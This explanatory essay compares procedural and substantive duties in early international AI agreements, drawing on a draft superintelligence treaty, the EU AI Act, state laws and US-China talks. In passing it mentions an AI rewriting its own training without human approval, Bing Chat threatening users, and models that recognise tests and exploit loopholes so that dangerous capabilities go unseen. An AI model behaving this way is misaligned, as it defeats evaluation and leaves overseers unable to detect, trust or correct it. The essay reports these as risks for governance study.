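# Procedural versus substantive obligations in early international AI agreements

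## What is the difference between a procedural and a substantive obligation?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments between states about the AI systems that their governments, companies and laboratories develop and use. They can contain both procedural and substantive obligations. A procedural obligation governs how a state acts or decides by requiring it to report, notify, consult, assess or disclose, without fixing the outcome. A substantive obligation fixes what a state may do or allow, for example through a cap, a ban or a required result. Some people who work on AI policy want the first agreements to consist mainly of procedural obligations, and would postpone fixed limits until the risks are clearer. Others want limits from the start because they expect that later ones would come only after harm had occurred.

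The two terms are older than AI policy, and environmental lawyers use them routinely. In *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, Brunnée's example of a substantive rule is the duty to prevent serious environmental harm across borders. Her examples of procedural duties include notifying, warning, informing and consulting other states, and carrying out impact assessments, which are written studies of an activity's likely effects.

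*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws almost the same distinction for AI. It defines substantive regulation as limiting what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation as limiting how they do it. It compares the two to food rules, where banning an ingredient removes certain products from sale, while requiring nutrition facts lets manufacturers sell any recipe as long as buyers can read what is in it.

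Casper and colleagues write about rules for developers, so their wording needs some adjustment before it fits a treaty, which binds states. Those states then have to pass and enforce laws at home. The contrast between "what" and "how" can also mislead. In ordinary English, a ban on one training method is a rule about how developers work, but it removes an option completely, just as an ingredient ban does. A more reliable test is whether a state that has met the duty may still go ahead with the activity. If it may, the duty is procedural.

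### One worry, written as five clauses

Suppose several governments worry about an AI system that does AI research without human direction. It picks the experiments, rewrites the training code and produces stronger successors faster than people can check them. Negotiators could turn that worry into very different clauses, and the table gives five illustrative ones. Their computing thresholds come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI so far beyond human ability that it could destroy humanity.

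The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform when training a system. Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and almost two years to perform 10²⁴. Training the language model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft defines a "training run" as any computation that adjusts a model's internal parameters by a learning method, so fine-tuning a finished model also counts.

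| Clause | What the state must do | What it remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Notification.** *Each Party shall notify the treaty secretariat before any training run above 10²² FLOP on its territory.* | Find out about such runs, which in practice takes a domestic reporting law, and send the notice in time | Let the run start the next morning, at any size, whatever other states reply |
| **Incident reporting.** *Each Party shall report within 72 hours any case in which an AI system changed its own training, or began a training run, without a person's instruction.* | Make sure that it hears of such cases, and tell the others | Leave the system running and repair nothing |
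| **Assessment.** *Before any run above 10²² FLOP, each Party shall ensure that the developer completes and discloses a study of whether the new system could do AI research without human direction.* | Require the study, and check that it exists before training begins | Let the run proceed even if the study's answer is yes |
| **Compute cap.** *No Party shall conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.* | Forbid larger runs, and find and stop any that start | Train any number of systems below the cap, and improve them by other means |
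| **Method ban.** *No Party shall conduct or permit training in which an AI system designs and launches changes to its own training without a person's approval.* | Outlaw the method and enforce the law | Train at any scale in other ways, including with AI assistants whose proposals a person approves |

The notification, incident and assessment clauses are procedural. A state could comply with all of them and still build the system that everyone fears. Other governments gain information from these clauses, and notices and assessments provide it early enough for them to object.

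The compute cap and the method ban are substantive, but that doesn't guarantee they work. A compute cap limits only one ingredient of AI development. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that systems would keep improving under such a cap through better training data and better algorithms. The superintelligence draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that held, a developer working at the cap four years into the treaty could build a system that would have needed about eighty times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore adds restrictions on research into more efficient training methods.

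A capability cap would address the worry directly by banning the building or release of systems that exceed a stated level of performance on a stated task. The draft's commentary describes such caps as preferable in principle, but the draft limits computation instead because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new system will be able to do.

Numerical limits have the advantage of leaving less room for disputes over meaning than verbal rules do. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The method ban in the table is more open to dispute, because a laboratory could keep using the method and still meet the letter of the ban by adding a procedure in which an engineer approves every change without reading it.

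### Mixed duties

Plenty of duties have a procedural part and a substantive part, and they are often the ones that negotiators find attractive.

A rule requiring developers to publish a safety policy and then follow it can combine both kinds of obligation. The duty to publish is procedural, since the developer chooses the content. The duty to follow the policy can be substantive. If a developer has written that it will not train a certain kind of system without a certain safeguard, that commitment becomes legally binding. The limit is only as strict as the developer's wording, so a vague policy requires little. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) places a similar duty on states. Its parties must "formulate, implement, publish and regularly update" national programmes of measures against climate change, and each state decides, within the treaty's general aims,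 which measures its programme contains.

An "if-then" commitment combines a procedural obligation with a substantive one that may follow it. A treaty might provide that if tests show a system can carry out a research project unaided, then its developer must stop further training until a stated safeguard is in place. The developer has only a duty to test until that finding is made, and then it must meet a required result. It matters who makes the finding, because if developers judge their own tests, the substantive obligation may never take effect. Under the superintelligence draft, an international technical body makes the decision and can order a pause when monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

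The same draft also contains a licensing requirement that resembles a duty to notify. States must report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and the report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. The run may begin only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. By the test given above, this is a substantive obligation, because a state can file a flawless report and still be refused permission to start the run.

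Even a simple reporting duty needs a trigger, the threshold or event that activates it, and somebody has to decide where to set it. The drafters chose 10²² FLOP because hobbyists would not cross that line by accident and because models trained at that scale "have so far appeared to be innocuous". Their choice rests on a judgement about danger, which they had to make with the same limited knowledge that makes caps hard to set. Casper and colleagues accept that computation can be a poor proxy for risk. They argue that the error does little harm when the trigger only leads to registration, since some companies will just do more paperwork than intended, whereas a rule that keeps models off the market needs careful weighing of costs and benefits. Their argument covers a trigger that catches too much, but one that catches too little is more serious because other states then don't learn about a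 dangerous run.

Some lawyers doubt that the distinction is worth drawing. Brunnée cites Judge Donoghue of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, who wrote that she did not find it useful. In her view, a state that plans a risky project without due care can breach its duty to prevent harm even if no harm follows. This makes the distinction difficult to apply to broad duties of care, in which assessing a risk is part of preventing it. The difficulty matters less for the clauses in the table, where one can say fairly exactly whether a state may proceed.

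### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Procedural and substantive duties can each be legally binding or non-binding. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the UNFCCC's duties to compile and publish national emissions inventories are legally binding, partly because the treaty uses the word "shall". Other reporting schemes are voluntary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima Process, in which companies publish how their conduct compares with a code. A substantive promise can also lack legal force. If heads of government declared at a summit that they would never permit a certain kind of AI system, no court could hold them to it. Even a signed treaty usually binds a state only after the state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force.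 The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), was still not binding in March 2026.

Lawyers also separate duties of conduct from duties of result. A duty of result requires a state to bring about a specified thing, while a duty of conduct requires its best efforts, even if they fail. Procedural duties can be duties of result. In its opinion, the ICJ classed the duties to publish inventories, to formulate and publish national programmes and to communicate information as obligations of result, so a government that files nothing has broken the treaty, however hard it tried. The Court did not include the duty to implement the programmes in that list. Its example of a duty of conduct was the duty to co-operate in developing cleaner technologies.

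The duty to prevent serious environmental harm across borders, which lawyers call substantive, is a duty of conduct. It requires due diligence, meaning reasonable care, which Brunnée describes as having suitable rules and enforcing them vigilantly. A state that has taken such care does not break the law if an accident still happens. An AI treaty could easily likewise combine a strict duty to send notices with a much looser one to "take appropriate measures" against uncontrolled AI research.

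### Treaty vocabulary

States often spread their duties over several texts. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, institutions and general duties, and leaves specific limits to later treaties called protocols. The UNFCCC is the standard example. The Kyoto Protocol, made under it, added numerical limits on the emissions of certain developed countries. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a country can belong to the convention without being bound by the protocol's limits.

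The member states of a convention meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties (COP). Under the UNFCCC, the COP can adopt protocols. Its ordinary decisions bind the parties where the treaty provides for that, as the ICJ explained, and otherwise may be evidence of how the parties understand the text. An annex is a list or technical appendix attached to a treaty. Annex I of the UNFCCC lists the countries with heavier duties, while other treaties use annexes to list substances or equipment. Adding an item to such a list, known as listing, brings it under the treaty's existing duties.

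A framework convention has the same legal status as any other convention, as *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) notes in its discussion of a possible AI treaty. It is also not inherently procedural. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of what a framework convention on AI might look like, favours a hybrid that combines wide scope with specific obligations, from the start, on the issues where states already agree.

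### The Collingridge dilemma

The dispute over which duties should come first goes back to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, people could still change its course easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the usual reason, which is that a young technology is still changing and its effects show only once it is widely deployed and built into economic life. As Genus and Stirling recall, Collingridge advised governments to keep their options open and prefer decisions they could correct later, rather than wait. Those who want procedural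 duties to come first see duties to notify, report and assess as decisions of that kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from the same ignorance but reaches the opposite conclusion, that states should set conservative limits in advance because no one can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous system.

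## Why would procedural duties protect against rules made too early?

The argument for starting with procedural duties rests on five premises. First, people know too little about AI risk to set good limits, and what they know keeps changing. Second, a wrong limit in a treaty does damage for years before states correct it. Third, a mistaken duty to report or assess does much less damage. Fourth, reports and assessments supply the evidence needed to set good limits. Fifth, states agree to procedural duties more readily than to limits. Anyone who accepts all five has a reason to start with notification, assessment and incident reporting, and to add caps or bans later.

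Casper and colleagues defend part of this argument, though with national laws in mind. They argue that evidence is still thin, that mistaken procedural duties do little harm, and that these duties produce useful information. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas write about treaties in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, where they argue that treaties are slow to correct and that states can agree more easily on procedural duties.

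### Thin evidence and slow correction

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. The evidence they reviewed, all from before December 2025, is robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers that future systems might pose, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through their own tests that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A limit that suits one of these outcomes could suit the others badly. The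 report supports the premise that early rule-makers know too little, but it recommends no policy in response.

Politicians have used the same ignorance as a reason to delay regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues accept thin evidence as "a legitimate (but not necessarily decisive) argument" for postponing substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the companies that such rules would cover control much of the missing evidence. Without these rules, governments may wait a very long time for that evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write dangers down, since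 an opponent in court could use the documents.

The premise that rules are slow to correct applies specifically to treaties. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single detailed treaty, produced by pressure and hurried compromise, could lock in international AI law for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. They would rather preserve what they call "option value", the freedom to write a better rule later.

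Finke shows why lifting a compute cap could be hard even if most parties wanted to lift it. He examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. Under the general law of treaties, parties can end a treaty without such terms if they all consent, which gives a veto to any state that profits from the cap. The parties would also have to agree on why they had imposed the cap, and some may have feared human extinction while others feared unemployment. Companies would also work to satisfy the letter of any condition for raising the cap.

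Finke's remedy is a fixed first term, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. A mistaken cap does less damage if it expires, so the concern about making rules too early counts most against caps with no expiry date. However, developers who expect a cap to lapse can spend the term preparing to expand.

Not every specific rule ages badly, either. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* examines the European Union's AI Act, which departs in places from the principle that laws should not single out particular technologies. The paper finds that the Act's specific provisions for general-purpose AI models significantly improved its scope and its ability to stay relevant. But the EU has a standing legislature that can amend the Act, and a new AI treaty might have nothing comparable.

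### Cheaper duties and easier agreement

Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that governments could adopt without first settling which AI risks are real. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks and have outsiders assess them too, monitor how people use the systems, report serious incidents, and document their computing resources, security and shutdown procedures. If a feared risk turns out not to exist, the wasted effort is again mostly paperwork.

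Procedural duties can protect against rules made too early, but a duty to report can itself be a mistake if the situation called for a limit. The mistake then results in all the harm that the limit would have prevented.

The measures are meant to produce evidence for later decisions, and Villalobos and Maas likewise expect a two-stage process to yield better-informed protocols. Casper and colleagues raise a difficulty with this in another context. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Incident reports are good at revealing harms that have begun on a small scale, but they may reveal little about a harm whose first occurrence is the disaster, so protection against such harms depends on assessments made in advance.

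Villalobos and Maas fear that AI law will split in two. The United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety that protects their lead, while China might lead countries of the Global South in another that stresses sharing the benefits. Initially vague duties could keep both groups in one framework convention and guarantee them a place in later negotiations. But Villalobos and Maas also cite the view that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked. If so, the disagreement that makes vague duties attractive will still be there when negotiators turn to substantive limits.

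Villalobos and Maas favor flexibility, but they have other, equally serious reservations about relying on procedure alone. Some governments may do only the minimum that a general duty requires. Protocols may take years, and states that ratified the vague convention may refuse to join them. The convention could create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. Villalobos and Maas also doubt that the world can safely begin with broad duties, because some AI risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair. Their hybrid therefore includes prohibitions from the start, for example on highly advanced systems that might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend.

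### A worked example with invented numbers

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, builds on the older observation that each kind of rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. In a treaty, a compute cap fixes the size of training runs but leaves the forgone benefits uncertain, while a reporting duty fixes what governments learn but leaves the harm uncertain. The choice between them depends on how large each uncertain loss is and how long it lasts.

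The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers. The units could be billions of dollars or any other common measure of loss.

Suppose states adopt a fixed cap now, and the probability that it is wrong is 0.6. A wrong cap causes a loss of 10 units a year for the 5 years states take to revise it. The expected loss is 0.6 × 10 × 5 = 30 units.

Suppose instead that they begin with procedural duties, which carry a loss of 1 a year. With probability 0.3, a limit was needed all along, and its absence adds a loss of 20 a year until limits arrive. The expected loss is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 for each year of waiting, compared with a total of 30 for the early cap. Starting with procedure is better if limits take 3 years, for a total of 21, but the early cap is better if they take 6 years, for a total of 42. The two policies have the same expected loss at 30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3 years.

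The early cap loses 6 a year on average until states revise it, while starting with procedural duties loses 7 a year until limits arrive. Because these rates are close, which approach loses less depends mainly on how long a wrong cap stays in force and how long limits take to arrive. The break-even point changes a lot under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Procedure first costs less if limits arrive within |
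|---|---|
| No change | 4.3 years |
| States revise a wrong cap after 2 years | 1.7 years |
| States revise a wrong cap after 10 years | 8.6 years |
| A missing limit costs 40 a year | 2.3 years |
| Reporting and assessment halve the harm from a missing limit | 7.5 years |

The calculation leaves out a good deal. It uses a single figure of 10 for the loss from a wrong cap, whether the cap is too low and forgoes benefits or too high and permits harm. It assumes that later limits are correct and cause no losses, although they could be wrong too. It also counts the benefits of an early cap even though states might refuse to sign the treaty. If the probability that the world needs no limit is 0.7, the probability that a cap is wrong can be only 0.6 if some unnecessary caps are harmless, perhaps because nobody wants to train above them. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that harm builds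 up evenly and stops on the day that limits arrive.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of early limits reject that last assumption. A government can repeal a bad rule and recover some of the lost growth, but it can't reverse a catastrophe, so they think it makes no sense to average the two. Some smaller steps are also irreversible. As Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published its weights, the internal numbers that make it work.

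Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) formalize this objection in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns by doing, since a larger scale reveals more about the effects, but this risks locking in a dangerous technology. It also learns by waiting, since some effects show only with time, but this delays the benefits. The regulator knows no more than the firm does, and the firm may bear too little of the harm or take too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm learns and however far its interests diverge from society's in these ways.

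They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator resets as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The cap stops a reckless firm from going further. A firm that stops short of the cap is keeping its options open in case of bad news, and they prove that this caution never leaves society worse off. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only one of the policies with the guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

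Koh and Sanguanmoo's result complicates the appeal to option value. Villalobos and Maas want to keep the choice of rule open. Postponing a limit does that, but it may remove the option to halt the technology, which Koh and Sanguanmoo show is valuable and which takes restraint now to preserve.

Supporters of putting procedure first can fairly reply that the model's regulator can impose a cap at once and reset it every period, which no group of negotiating states can do. The theorem therefore gives little support to a cap fixed for five years. The resets also depend on what the regulator knows, and governments would get much of that knowledge from reports and assessments, so the model supports an adjustable limit together with a steady supply of information.

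*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* outlines a path on which states first improve transparency and communication, then establish commitments, limits and the foundations of verification, and only then formalise the agreement. Its supporters and those who favour starting with procedural duties could take the same early steps. They disagree about whether states should conclude a binding treaty that does not yet contain limits.

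### Burden, secrets and false assurance

Other critics think that even procedural duties are too demanding, partly because reporting burdens firms. Casper and colleagues answer that reporting is far less of a burden than substantive rules would be, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding items on the list, such as risk assessments. This answer is good for the largest developers but weaker for a small company without a compliance department, though most small companies would be exempt if the duties applied only above a certain size of training run.

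A related fear is that the reported information could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them, and that a democratic society does not need to be protected from what it knows. Their reply also implies that procedural duties will not lead to limits unless someone acts on the reports.

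Secrecy is harder to deal with. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Casper and colleagues propose publishing redacted documents and giving the full versions to the authorities, which works well enough inside one country. Under a treaty, the reader might be a rival government, which could learn how to build the system from a detailed safety assessment. States can reduce this danger by exchanging less, for instance only the date and size of a training run, but they would then learn less about the risk. Limits have the same problem, because states need evidence that their rivals are obeying a cap. The superintelligence draft would have inspectors see the training code.

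The complaint about false assurance is the most damaging, because it concerns the value of the information. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in actual use. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A treaty could then produce reassuring assessments while the risk grew. Casper and colleagues concede that voluntary disclosure can mislead, since companies choose what to reveal. They rely on outside scrutiny to keep the disclosures accurate, including independent assessors and courts that compare developers' safety records. States have no international court that would routinely do this for AI developers, so a treaty would need a substitute. A cap on capabilities would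 depend on the same unreliable tests, though a cap on compute would not.

Much of this dispute is about values, such as how much growth to risk for a given gain in safety. But two of the claims for adopting procedural duties first are empirical and can be tested against the record of other treaties and laws. One is that states can easily revise these duties as knowledge changes. The other is that the duties restrain risky development while no limit is in force.

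## What do today's AI agreements and laws bind anyone to do?

In late 2026, most of the legally binding rules for developers of advanced AI were domestic or European Union laws, which place duties on companies, while states had promised one another far less. The table sorts the main instruments by who must act, whether the duties are legally binding and what kind they are. For the EU's AI Act, it covers only the duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

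| Instrument | Who must act | Legal force | Procedural duties | Substantive duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | States | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Assess risks, report to the other parties, consider whether some uses need a ban | General duties to protect human rights and democracy |
| US-China incident channel (2026) | The two governments | Political promise | Set up a channel for AI incidents, with no stated duty to send alerts | None |
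| Hiroshima Process reporting framework (2025) | Companies | Voluntary | Answer a questionnaire for publication | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Companies | Voluntary | Assess risks, publish a safety framework | Stop if risks pass a threshold that the company itself has set |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies | Binding since August 2025 | Notify, document, test, report serious incidents | Reduce the gravest risks, with no fixed level |
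| California's SB 53 | Companies | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Follow the published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Companies | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Follow the published framework |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None among its main terms |

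None of these instruments caps compute or capability. A developer that crosses the compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York laws takes on more duties but may continue training.

### The Council of Europe convention

The convention is the only treaty in the table. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted it with governments from several continents, including the United States, Japan and Argentina. It enters into force a few months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was not yet in force in March 2026.

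Article 16 is the central procedural provision of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. It requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must provide for monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use. Each party must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. This last duty is procedural even though it concerns a substantive limit, because a government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied.

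Article 24 also requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done to apply the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

The parties have wide latitude in how they carry out the convention. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the words "adopt or maintain" allow a state to rely on laws it already has, and it can also use administrative measures or non-binding guidance. Each party first assesses the risks itself and decides how to balance the competing interests. The convention does contain substantive duties, such as protecting human rights when public bodies use AI. But the drafters wrote that they did not intend to create new human rights obligations, so the substance comes mostly from the parties' existing obligations under other treaties and their own laws.

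The convention covers the whole life of an AI system, including stages such as planning, data collection, model building, fine-tuning and retirement. Its drafters expected this breadth to bring in future risks as well as current ones. But Article 3 exempts much of what worries people about the most advanced systems. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is outside its scope. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore ratify the convention and file every report on time without mentioning a military model or most of the research behind an unreleased one.

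Article 3 also lets each party choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The convention therefore resembles the framework conventions that Villalobos and Maas discuss, which set broad duties, provide for regular meetings and leave much to each state, but it lacks the early prohibitions they would add.

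### What companies have promised

The Hiroshima Process reporting framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 governments adopted in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has run the framework since February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in spring 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. A company that has never tested for a given danger can still take part by reporting that it hasn't.

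The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, go further on paper. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This second promise is an "if-then" commitment in which the "then" is a substantive obligation, and it is closer to a capability cap than anything else in these instruments. However, the company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the framework. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in late 2025, although twenty had promised one.

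The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest of the voluntary texts, and no court can enforce it. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, all of which concern how the company supervises itself.

### What companies must do by law

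The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

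The duty to mitigate is substantive, but it works like a duty of care. The Act does not state how much risk may remain, and the Commission can set that level only case by case. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No other instrument in the table lets a public authority move so directly from receiving information, such as a provider's assessments, to imposing a limit.

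Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which sets deadlines for incident reports. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

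California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, which matters because a dangerous system could do harm before its release. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

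New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that amendments bring it closer to California's law, and those amendments removed the prohibition. New York's lawmakers gave up a broad substantive rule and settled for disclosure, which supports the premise that procedural duties are easier to agree on.

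Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. These bans protect people from particular applications but do little to limit how powerful a model may become. Like the Council of Europe convention, the Act leaves out military, defence and national security uses.

The draft treaty on superintelligence would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. By the estimate given earlier, the run that produced DeepSeek-R1 used four times the compute the draft would allow, but was still below the EU threshold.

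### The US-China incident channel

China takes part in neither the Council of Europe convention nor the G7's process, although a few Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments. Its main arrangement with the United States on AI risk is a new channel for reporting incidents.

After Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a governmental dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first session took place in the United States in September, during a round of trade negotiations. It fell under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

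The incident channel came later, at President Xi Jinping's summit with Trump in Washington. In a fact sheet published late on 25 September, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The White House also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November.

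The Chinese announcement of 26 September, in *Urgent* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua, has almost the same content but uses different terms. The two sides would establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence, hold the next round in November and set up "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua did not use it. The difference could matter if the two governments have to define which systems the channel covers. "Super intelligence" ordinarily means systems far beyond human ability, and the incidents of 2026 involved no such systems.

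Neither announcement requires a government to send anything. The governments agreed to establish a channel, and either could set one up and staff it without ever using it to report an incident. In arms control, this is called a confidence-building measure, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, used that term for the dialogue, according to the U.S. government's international broadcaster, VOA. McGuire also thought that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating.

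In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, described a direct channel through which the two sides would alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Serious" narrows the September wording, though he did not define it. He also expected the governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping the technology under human control. That exchange, if it happens, would cover prevention as well as accidents, but neither side would have to act on what it learned.

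### Shenzhen and human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. Rediff (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

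An understanding like this would be substantive because it rules out an option, but it is the least documented part of the arrangement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. The main evidence is what Bessent said in interviews, and his wording varied. The first half of his statement covers any military decision, but later in the same interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Under the narrower version, an AI system could pick targets unaided once a person had approved the operation.

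According to Xinhua's account, which Rediff reported alongside Bessent's, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This statement is about AI in general, and Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The two leaders may have agreed on more than China chose to publish, or Bessent may have described a general sentiment as an agreement.

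The idea has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, which makes its terms harder to apply. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could simply approve a whole operation or whether a person would have to confirm every strike. A commander who approves a machine's recommendations without examining them poses the same problem as the engineer who signs off on training changes unread. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions stay with people. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone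 would monitor compliance.

Trump has said different things about regulating AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 20 November, as Frudd reports, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and after the summit he said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the same summit, according to VOA, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent treated the military understanding as separate from the race to develop AI, in which he said the United States had to stay ahead.

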